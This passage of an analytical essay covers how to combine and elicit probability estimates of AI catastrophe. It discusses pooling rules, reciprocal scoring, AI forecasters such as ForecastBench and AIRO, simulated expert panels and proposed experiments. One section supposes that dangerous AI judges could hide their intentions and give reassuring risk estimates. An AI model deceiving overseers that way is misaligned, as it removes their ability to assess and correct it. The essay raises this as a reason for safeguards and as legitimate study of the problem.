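The geometric mean of the probabilities gives nearly the same answer here, but it treats an event and its opposite inconsistently. As Colson and Cooke note, the geometric mean of 1% and 99% is about 10%, although both probabilities are equally far from 50%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50%. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the probabilities, gives about 2%.

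The median is the usual choice for surveys, but when a group has two camps of similar size, whom the organisers invite can determine the result. If 12 people say 20% and 11 say 0.12%, the median is 20%. If two of the 12 had not been invited, it would be 0.12%.

The mean is reasonable if a decision-maker thinks that one camp is right but can't tell which. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, the overall risk is 10.1%. A drawback is that the low estimate hardly affects the mean. If evidence persuaded the sceptics to lower their figure a thousandfold, the mean would fall only to 10%.

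The geometric mean of the odds has the opposite weakness. The same change would reduce it from 1.7% to about 0.05%, and a single answer of zero would reduce it to zero. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration gave an initial estimate of 0.0000001%. If ten others had said 0.12%, this estimate would have lowered the combined one by a factor of about 3.6. Few people can tell such tiny probabilities apart, so organisers who use this rule should set a lower limit on answers before seeing any.

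An advantage of using odds is that the result is the same whether the judges combine their estimates before or after learning something new. Suppose everyone accepts a finding with a likelihood ratio of five. Updating both estimates and then combining them gives 8%, and so does updating the combined 1.7%. With the mean, updating first gives 28% and combining first gives 36%. This consistency would be useful in a divided procedure where the dossier is updated regularly.

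The Good Judgment Project's best formula also moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. This makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, because each would be more confident if they had all of it. Judges who have read the same dossier differ much less in the evidence they have, so the adjustment is harder to justify. It would also have a large effect on a small risk. Squaring the odds, for example, would turn 1.7% into 0.03%.

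In the 33 studies, averaging experts' full distributions was much better calibrated than averaging the ends of their ranges, as the simplest version of the IDEA protocol does. Averaging the ends gave calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 cases. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the full distributions instead spreads the probability over the values that either expert thought plausible.

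No study can show which rule is best for probabilities of AI catastrophe, because that would require known outcomes. The choice of rule can still decide a policy. If a government would pay for a safeguard whenever the risk is above 5%, it would pay if it used the mean but not if it used the geometric mean of the odds. Organisers should therefore choose the main rule before they collect any answers and show the result under at least one other. They should also publish the individual estimates, because with two camps this far apart, the combined figure may be the least informative number in the report.

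### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Weights help to select good judges, but organisers also want judges to work hard and answer honestly. If a question will resolve soon, they can pay for accuracy. For an outcome in 2100, they can use reciprocal scoring, as the XPT did, and pay each judge according to how close their answer is to another skilled team's median.

The reasoning is that people can best predict what careful people will say by studying the question carefully. Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) why this might fail. Suppose three people will win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, but they could also all answer zero without doing any work, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change.

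The lazy solution stops working if everyone knows that at least one person always does the research, and believes that anyone who does it will reach the same answer. The first condition is easy to meet with conscientious forecasters, but the second doesn't seem to hold for AI extinction, since people in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks on the question and still disagreed by a factor of more than 100.

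Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups, which could win a prize for accuracy, for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or only through a lottery. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as rewarding accuracy directly, though it did slightly worse on a second measure that used people's full ranges.

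This is good evidence that the method motivates people, but the conditions were favourable. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that people have a stronger reason to look for the truth when they are predicting a more skilled group than when they are predicting their equals. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, which tied their forecasts to reality. Neither team's answer to a question about 2100 is tied to reality in this way.

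In a second study, two teams, each with a dozen skilled forecasters, estimated how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. In the summer of 2020, their median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. Skilled forecasters can therefore agree closely about which policies work best and still badly misjudge the size of the danger.

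The main risk of using reciprocal scoring for AI questions is that it rewards conformity. Suppose a judge believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 0.4%. The judge will score best by answering 0.4%. A judge who thinks the risk is one in a million but has the same expectation about the other team would also answer 0.4%, and the organisers would see a consensus that neither judge believes. Now that the XPT's medians are public, participants in a new tournament could also look them up instead of doing their own analysis.

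After the COVID-19 tournament, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at about 15%, which would hardly matter in a debate where estimates differ by factors of ten. The incentive to adjust an answer would be stronger for someone whose view of AI risk is far from the expected median.

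The method also discourages people from using evidence that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams wouldn't help with confidential test results that only one company's staff have seen. A divided procedure could handle this case better, because the organisers can show both teams the same evidence.

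Separating evidence gathering from probability judgment could also make people more willing to share information, since those who want to win a forecasting prize have a reason to keep useful facts to themselves. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests rewarding forecasters for their group's accuracy, or separating the people who gather information from those who make predictions. The forecasters could then say which information changed their minds, and the gatherers could get credit for it.

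Organisers who use reciprocal scoring could ask each judge for two numbers, their own probability and their prediction of the other team's median, and pay only for the second. Judges would then lose no money by reporting an unusual belief, but they also would not be rewarded for thinking hard about it. If the two numbers were far apart for many judges, the organisers would know that the apparent consensus was partly a guess about what other people would say.

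## Using AI systems as the judges

An AI system can judge a dossier once with a particular item and once without it, and the difference between its two estimates shows the item's effect. Human judges can't forget what they have read, so measuring this with people takes a new group for each item. AI judges can also read hundreds of pages, estimate every step of a risk model without tiring, and start again whenever the evidence changes.

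AI systems can also gather evidence quickly, though this is only useful if their probabilities are good. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a language model can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose AI forecaster read election results in Amharic to answer one question about Ethiopia.

### How AI forecasters compare with people in late 2026

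ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a continuing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Half of its questions are *dataset questions*, which a program writes from records such as interest rates and share prices. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. An index reports the results, with higher scores being better:

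index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives forecasting scores on a scale where saying 50% to everything scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61. The top two scores correspond to a Brier score of about 0.097, and the score for ordinary people to about 0.138.

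The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI (p = 0.41), and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). These results don't prove that the systems are equal to superforecasters, but the gap is small.

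Cassi's system works in stages. The early ones write sub-questions, search for information and discard anything out of date or irrelevant. Several models then forecast from what remains, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final answer. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, cites an estimate by the forecasting site Metaculus that software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models would. Nobody has measured how much of that improvement comes from separating the stages and how much from having better information.

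The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions. The AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and made few updates, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally forecast. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its project's experiments found that teamwork improves accuracy. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

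Another problem with market questions is that the prompt includes the market's own price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that copying this price would score 70.9 on these questions. Cassi's system scored 76.6, and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored 75.6. Three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying.

In a stricter test of 527 forecasters, Dominus found 442 that were significantly less accurate than the market and none that was demonstrably more accurate. The test was slightly unfair to the forecasters because it used market prices from the day the forecasts were due, while the prompts showed prices ten days older. Dominus also compared how the institute's baseline models, which have no search tools, did on the same questions with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, the latter hardly better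 than forecasting 50% every time.

AI judges would have no useful prediction market price to copy when estimating the risk of human extinction, because a contract on extinction could never pay its winners. Evidence from domain experts might replace that price, but ForecastBench doesn't test whether it would.

Metaculus has more recent comparisons with people. Preseen's system came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. On 20 August, partway through the Summer Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville cautions that these are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests.

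Metaculus also runs a direct contest between professional forecasters and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

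The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as skilled people on questions that resolve within months. An organiser who accepts a superforecaster's judgment on such questions has little reason to reject an AI system's.

### AIRO's estimates of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) dashboard already uses AI systems to estimate catastrophic risk. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on a general index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

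The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the models make new forecasts every week. Each one chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources. AIRO then reports the median of the four answers, without weights. These are the medians from 10 September 2026, where a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity:

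| Period | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The models' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is higher than the 2% median among LEAP's experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the four models' estimates range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two estimates must be between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the estimates are therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5's is well below them.

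AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the highest capability score that any AI system will have in six months, then estimates the risk if the score is higher or lower than expected. If the score reached the 75th percentile of each model's forecast, the risk estimate for 2030 would be 1.42 times as high, or about 0.67%.

In AIRO, each model both gathers evidence and judges the probability. If Opus 5 gives a low estimate, readers can't tell from the number alone whether it found different evidence from the others or weighed the same evidence differently. The lists of sources help a little, but organisers could find out by switching off the web searches and giving all four models the same dossier from domain experts. If their estimates stayed just as far apart, the disagreement would come from judgment.

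### Panels of simulated experts

*Scalable Delphi* comes closer to separating evidence gathering from judgment, because the organisers supply the evidence. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model play five experts, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert read the same briefing and gave an estimate with reasons. Another instance of the model then summarised the answers anonymously, as the organiser of a human Delphi panel would, and the experts answered again.

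The quantities in a risk model usually have no known values, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on results they could check. They took three published tests of how well AI systems carry out cybersecurity tasks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the others in a single round. Estimates from panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the remaining results.

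The panels were less good at judging their own uncertainty. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

To test whether the panels had been using the information they were given, Lorenz and Fritz then withheld the names of the AI systems and a description of the test. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one test and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. They take this as evidence that the panels respond to what they read. But most of the improvement came from learning which AI systems had taken the test, and a language model may already have learned from its training data how capable those systems are. A judge in a divided procedure would often need to weigh findings it had never seen before.

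The next comparison was with two panels of human experts, who had estimated how likely attackers would be to create working malware with help from AI systems of increasing ability. The human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's simulated panel differed from the first human panel by only 5 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Both simulated panels, like the human panels, gave higher estimates for more capable AI. This agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the experts were right, which nobody knows.

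The simulated panels also repeated a study of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Their estimates of the average ransom were far below the human experts'. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. The written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two figures to get $165,000 per attack, although the question was only about victims who paid. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Correcting the same misunderstanding in a human panel would have meant calling everyone back.

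Simulated and human panels disagreed most about open-ended numbers, such as how many attackers there would be, and about the distant future. Lorenz and Fritz used two simulated panels to repeat a study in which specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under high warming, the human median was 120 millimetres and both simulated panels gave about 65. For 2300, the medians of the two simulated panels differed by a factor of 2.6. Estimates of AI catastrophe involve both open-ended numbers and the distant future.

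Calling the simulated experts a panel also overstates how many separate opinions they provide. In the ransomware study's first round, different simulated experts on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same expert on different models differed by 4.8. After the exchange of reasons, the difference between experts on the same model shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models hardly changed. The narrow final range mostly shows that estimates from the same model are similar. Organisers should therefore use several models and report the spread between them, rather than add more simulated experts.

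### Whether the accuracy extends to catastrophe

The doubt about superforecasters' short-run records also applies to AI systems. All 297 scored questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest resolved between January and May of that year, whereas AIRO's main estimates are for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Records of this kind can even reward forecasters for dismissing rare disasters. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe each year. On average it takes 50 years for one to happen, and until then people who say 0% score better than those who correctly say 2%. A developer who trains an AI forecaster on a few years of resolved questions could teach it to dismiss disasters and not notice, because its scores would improve.

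AI forecasters also have a known weakness on questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?". Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists told Alexander that the systems have probably improved but are still worse than top superforecasters. Risk models and cruxes consist almost entirely of these questions, so a system's overall record on ForecastBench may overstate how well it can estimate the steps towards a catastrophe.

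AI forecasters have also struggled to predict AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September.

Researchers can test some of these abilities in an artificial world. The institute is having AI systems forecast outcomes in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can measure the true probability of an outcome by replaying the game thousands of times from the same point, and they can change one decision to see how the outcome changes. They could find one disaster that occurs in 0.4% of games and another that occurs in 3%, then check whether an AI judge can distinguish the two probabilities. Researchers can't use history to test estimates of human extinction risk in this way, but success in a game would still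 be only modest evidence about the real world.

### What the models have already read

Language models learn from text that includes many published estimates of AI risk. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models, without web access, ESPAI's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

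Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to have reached this figure independently. Their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources 18% of the time. Letting them reason for longer hardly changed the estimates, as one would expect if they were mostly recalling a typical figure. But more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, so something else affects the answers too. A typical model gave 7% at the cheapest end and 13.2% at the most expensive end.

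A dossier can lead a judge to count the same evidence twice if the judge's starting estimate already reflects the views of people who knew about that evidence. Suppose a model starts at 10%, based on the opinions of researchers who know about a famous experiment. The dossier describes that experiment, and the model assigns it a likelihood ratio of two. The estimate rises to 18%, even though the original 10% already took the experiment into account.

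The same problem makes rerunning the judge less useful. The model may still use a well-known argument it learned in training after that argument is deleted from the dossier, so the estimate may barely change even if the argument is the main reason for it. Reruns are more informative for findings that appeared after the model's training ended, or for confidential evidence that it can't have seen. For these, organisers could report how much the evidence changed the estimate and pay less attention to the starting estimate.

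### Errors that the models share

Combining judges improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. If *n* equally skilled judges have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their answers changes the typical error as follows:

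error of the average = error of one judge × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

Averaging four judges' estimates makes the error 37% smaller than a single judge's if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but only 9% smaller if the correlation is 0.77. At the higher correlation, adding a thousand more judges would bring the reduction to only 12%.

The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates the problem, because some of it is luck. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both miss by 80 percentage points, though neither made a mistake. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by testing different combinations of models on Metaculus questions. It also reports that many leading models make very similar forecasts. The best combinations included accurate models that differed from each other, and Grok 4 contributed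 disproportionately because its forecasts were unusual.

AIRO uses only one model per family, but its four launch models are less varied than they seem, since two are from OpenAI and two are from Anthropic. Requiring four different developers might improve accuracy more than choosing the four models with the highest capability scores.

Organisers can also vary what the judges read. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a study in which AI systems given different evidence were less likely to conform to the group, and revised their answers more substantially, than systems given the same evidence. It also reports that discussion improved accuracy among different models but not among copies of one model. Each AI judge could therefore read a different part of the dossier, exchange reasons with the others, and then read the whole dossier before giving a final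 estimate.

### Judging systems like themselves

An AI judge asked whether AI systems can be trusted was trained by a developer that sells them. That training affects the judge's answers about risk, whether or not anyone intends it to. Kauk found that models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher risk estimates than models from American ones, after allowing for differences such as price and release date.

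A more serious worry is that an AI judge may be least reliable when the danger is greatest. Suppose an honest AI judge would give a reassuring estimate 90% of the time if advanced AI were safe and 30% of the time if it were dangerous. A reassuring estimate would then favour safety by a likelihood ratio of three. But if dangerous AI systems hid their intentions when acting as judges, they might also give a reassuring estimate 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be one, so a reassuring estimate would provide no evidence of safety.

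Current models show no obvious sign of downplaying the danger. AIRO's estimates are higher than those of LEAP's experts, and when Kauk asked for the most likely cause of a catastrophe, 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI. Models may also have some useful knowledge of themselves. Kauk cites experiments in which they predicted which questions they would answer correctly and described tendencies they had acquired in training, though this ability is unreliable. If it improves, an AI judge might contribute evidence about its own behaviour that no human expert could supply. Organisers would then need to treat it as a source with a stake in the result and have someone else weigh its evidence.

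Human judges are also useful because, as Harford points out, much of the value of forecasting comes from working through the question. Officials who receive a finished probability from a machine miss that. Organisers could have AI systems estimate the many narrow steps of a risk model and ask people to judge the few that depend on whether AI systems are honest. People and AI systems could also answer some of the same questions, so that organisers would see any large disagreement before anyone relied on the result.

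## Running a divided procedure and testing whether it helps

Suppose a government asks a research institute for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. The example below uses invented people and numbers to show how the institute could divide the work.

### One estimate from start to finish

The institute starts with a question that someone could settle in 2050. By 31 December 2050, will AI have caused the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a period of five years or less? AI counts as the cause if that many people would not have died without an AI system's actions or the help it gave to people.

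Two staff members then look for gaps in the wording. One asks whether a nuclear war would count if it started because an AI warning system falsely reported an attack. The institute decides that it would and revises the question to say so. Otherwise some judges would include such a war and others wouldn't, and their answers would differ for a reason unrelated to their views on risk.

The institute then assigns the roles:

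- Twelve domain experts supply the evidence. Four study how AI systems behave, and two each work on cybersecurity, infectious disease, nuclear command and regulation.
- An editor with no public position on AI risk compiles the dossier. Two of the experts, one worried and one not, check it for omissions.
- Seven generalist forecasters with good records, including on questions about AI, act as the judges.

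The editor has to decide which evidence gets the most space. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the 2023 debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters, reports that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about alignment research. The editor gives most of the pages to these three subjects.

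The judges first estimate the risk from what they already know. They then spend two weeks with the dossier, which leaves out the experts' own probabilities, and make a second estimate. Finally, they question the experts in writing and on a call, and make a third estimate. They give each estimate privately, with a paragraph of reasons.

| Judge | Before the dossier | After the dossier | After questioning the experts |
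|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| C | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2% |
| D | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| E | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| F | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| G | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Pooled (geometric mean of the odds) | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Plain mean | 2.6% | 2.3% | 3.4% |

Questioning the experts changed the result most, multiplying the pooled odds by 2.1, while the dossier multiplied them by 1.2. The judges' reasons show why. According to the dossier, companies could switch off a misbehaving AI system within an hour. Judge C asked what would happen to the hospitals and power companies that relied on it. The cybersecurity experts replied that in two of three recent drills, operators had put off the shutdown for more than a day because services like these depended on the system. They hadn't mentioned these delays earlier because everyone in their field knew about them.

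Judge D had estimated the chances that a sufficiently capable AI system would exist, that the system or its users would attempt something catastrophic, that the safeguards would fail, and that the harm would reach a tenth of humanity. After the call, D doubled the third figure:

before the call: 60% × 25% × 20% × 50% = 1.5%

after the call: 60% × 25% × 40% × 50% = 3%

The judges might also have raised their estimates only because they had more time to think. To check, the institute had seven other judges read the dossier and answer twice, three weeks apart, without contacting the experts. This second group's pooled estimate rose from 1.2% to 1.3%, so the experts' replies probably caused most of the change in the main panel.

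The institute reports the pooled figure of 2.6%, using the rule it chose in advance, and gives the plain mean of 3.4% beside it. The dossier raised the pooled figure but lowered the mean, because G's drop of two percentage points outweighed the other judges' small rises in the mean. The institute also reports the final range of 0.5% to 8%, and shows that leaving out any one judge would put the pooled figure between 2.1% and 3.4%.

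The reasons may be more useful to the government than any of these numbers. A and G both accept the evidence about shutdowns, but A thinks governments would ban the most dangerous systems after a first serious accident, while G thinks rivalry between countries would prevent a ban. If the institute repeats the exercise, it should recruit more experts on how governments respond to accidents and fewer on AI.

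### Superforecasters reviewing an expert's report

Good Judgment has run something similar with real forecasters. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written a long report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Superforecasters reviewed it individually, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their forecasts until May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives the results:

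| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
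| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six premises | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their figures for the first three multiply to about 42% and his to about 21%, while for the last three theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. A single overall probability would not have shown this reversal.

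Part of the gap comes from the last premise, which asks whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that this is largely a question of ethics. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for it, the product of their six estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%. An organiser can keep the ethical question out of the forecast by asking about an observable event, such as a number of deaths.

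The exercise can't show whether the report improved anyone's forecasts. The published results don't include estimates from before the superforecasters read the report, there was no comparison group, and more superforecasters joined between the rounds. Carlsmith read their reviews and changed his mind only a little.

### A four-arm experiment

Testing a divided procedure requires a few hundred questions about AI that resolve within a year or so, such as whether a company will report a certain kind of incident or a government will pass a particular law. Four groups, or arms, would answer them:

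1. domain experts alone
2. generalist forecasters alone
3. generalists with a dossier from other experts
4. generalists with the dossier and those experts' probabilities

For each generalist, a computer would randomly assign every question to one of the last three arms. Each generalist would then work in all three arms without seeing the same question twice. A random half of the experts would write the dossiers and the other half would forecast, because writing a dossier might improve an expert's forecasts.

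Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* sets a sensible standard for comparing people with AI systems. Both should forecast the same questions at the same time, under the same rules and with the same information. The experiment should meet this standard, except where it varies the information on purpose.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Experts alone and generalists alone | Whether the experts' extra knowledge outweighs any advantage generalists have in judging probability |
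| Generalists with and without the dossier | Whether experts can pass on useful evidence |
| Dossier with and without the experts' probabilities | Whether the probabilities add knowledge missing from the dossier or pull judges towards the experts' mistakes |
| Experts alone and generalists with the dossier | Whether dividing the work beats an ordinary expert survey |

The last comparison matters most to an organiser, but it doesn't show whether experts or generalists are better at judging evidence. The dossier combines what several experts know, so a generalist who reads it may have better information than an expert working alone. Adding a fifth arm, in which experts forecast after reading the same dossier, would separate the effect of the evidence from the forecasters' skill in judging it.

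The experiment also needs a placebo. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), forecasters who could consult an AI adviser were more accurate than a control group. But an adviser that the researchers had deliberately made worse helped about as much, with no statistically significant difference. Perhaps consulting any adviser makes people think harder. Some generalists should therefore get an equally long dossier compiled by a non-expert from news stories.

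### Experiments that ran parts of it

No published study seems to have compared all four arms, on AI or any other subject, but several have tested parts of the design.

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked experts and non-experts to forecast the results of experiments, a comparison like the one between the first two arms. They picked out the best non-experts using measures such as effort and accuracy on some of the forecasts, and this group beat the experts on the remaining forecasts. This supports choosing judges by testing them, but the non-experts received no evidence from the experts.

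Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, divided the work between experts and a fixed rule. They described eight real conflicts, such as a strike by nurses, and asked experts to list similar past cases, rate how similar each one was and say how it had ended. The rule then took the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who simply predicted the outcome and 28% for chance. For a dispute over water between neighbouring countries, the rule's forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the experts' direct predictions.

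This is one of the most direct tests of the idea, but it has weaknesses. The experts were not randomly assigned, and those who couldn't think of a similar case counted as unaided. The improvement may have come from recalling past cases, which an expert could do without handing the forecast to someone else. For AI, the method would suit questions with plenty of precedents, such as how governments respond to industrial accidents.

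Researchers have also compared how well people and formulas predict outcomes from the same evidence. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) analysed 17 studies that made this comparison for applicants' success at work or in education. The formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than the people did, even when the people knew the job and the organisation well.

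Kuncel and colleagues also describe earlier research in which a formula using a judge's own average weights outperformed that judge, because it applied the weights the same way every time. Building such a formula requires many judgments by the same person, but no known outcomes. Organisers could build one from a forecaster's answers to a hundred similar questions about AI incidents, but not from a single estimate for 2050.

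Other experiments gave outsiders access to informed people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a text that they couldn't read but their advisers could. They were right 84% of the time after hearing two people argue for opposite answers, and 74% after hearing one person who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When that single adviser was arguing for the wrong answer, the judges were fooled 40% of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses a similar task and adds a judge who can read the whole text, which gives an upper limit on how well an outsider could do. An experiment on AI risk estimates could set a similar limit by letting some generalists question the experts as much as they like.

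Two experiments with AI advisers suggest that a one-sided dossier may make people's judgments less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two advisers argued opposite sides, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% when a single adviser argued a randomly chosen side.

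The single adviser was persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When it disagreed with people who were wrong, 75% switched to the right answer, and when it disagreed with people who were right, about half switched to the wrong one. Their final Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. With two advisers it was 0.231, slightly better than 0.25.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern for little-known scientific developments. Two opposed advisers raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. With two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Organisers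 who use AI judges should therefore check that each model benefits from a two-sided dossier.

All these debates were about facts that someone already knew. An adviser defending the truth could point to evidence that settled the question, which nobody can do for an event in 2050.

The data for a better test may already exist. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) describes part of the IARPA tournament in which forecasters read other people's reasons for questions they had already answered. They gave 105,780 ratings of how useful the reasons were, and could then revise their forecasts. The study analyses the ratings but not the revisions. If records of the revisions survive, someone could check which reasons made readers more accurate. Forecasters rather than domain experts wrote the reasons, so this check would not show whether experts' reasons help.

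### How many questions it would take

On ordinary questions, organisers can estimate the size of the experiment with a standard formula:

number of questions ≈ (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

Here d is the average improvement in the Brier score, and s is the standard deviation of that improvement across questions. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If a dossier improves the score by 0.02 and s is 0.1, the experiment needs 196 questions. If the improvement is only 0.01, it needs 784. Metaculus's summer 2026 contest had this problem. Wilson reports that the professionals' lead over the AI systems was small compared with the variation between questions.

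Rare events are harder. Suppose one forecaster gives 3% to every event in a set, another gives 0.4%, and 3% is correct. The logarithmic score gives each forecaster the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. On average, each question favours the better forecaster by:

0.03 × ln(0.03 ÷ 0.004) + 0.97 × ln(0.97 ÷ 0.996) ≈ 0.0348

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to a total of ln 20, or about 3.00. The expected evidence therefore reaches 20 to 1 after about 86 independent questions (3.00 ÷ 0.0348). But that is only an average, and luck matters a great deal because about two or three of the 86 events will happen:

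| Events that happen, out of 86 | Chance of this | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10 to 1 for the 0.4% forecaster |
| One | 19% | 1.3 to 1 for the 0.4% forecaster |
| Two | 25% | 6 to 1 for the 3% forecaster |
| Three or more | 48% | At least 47 to 1 for the 3% forecaster |

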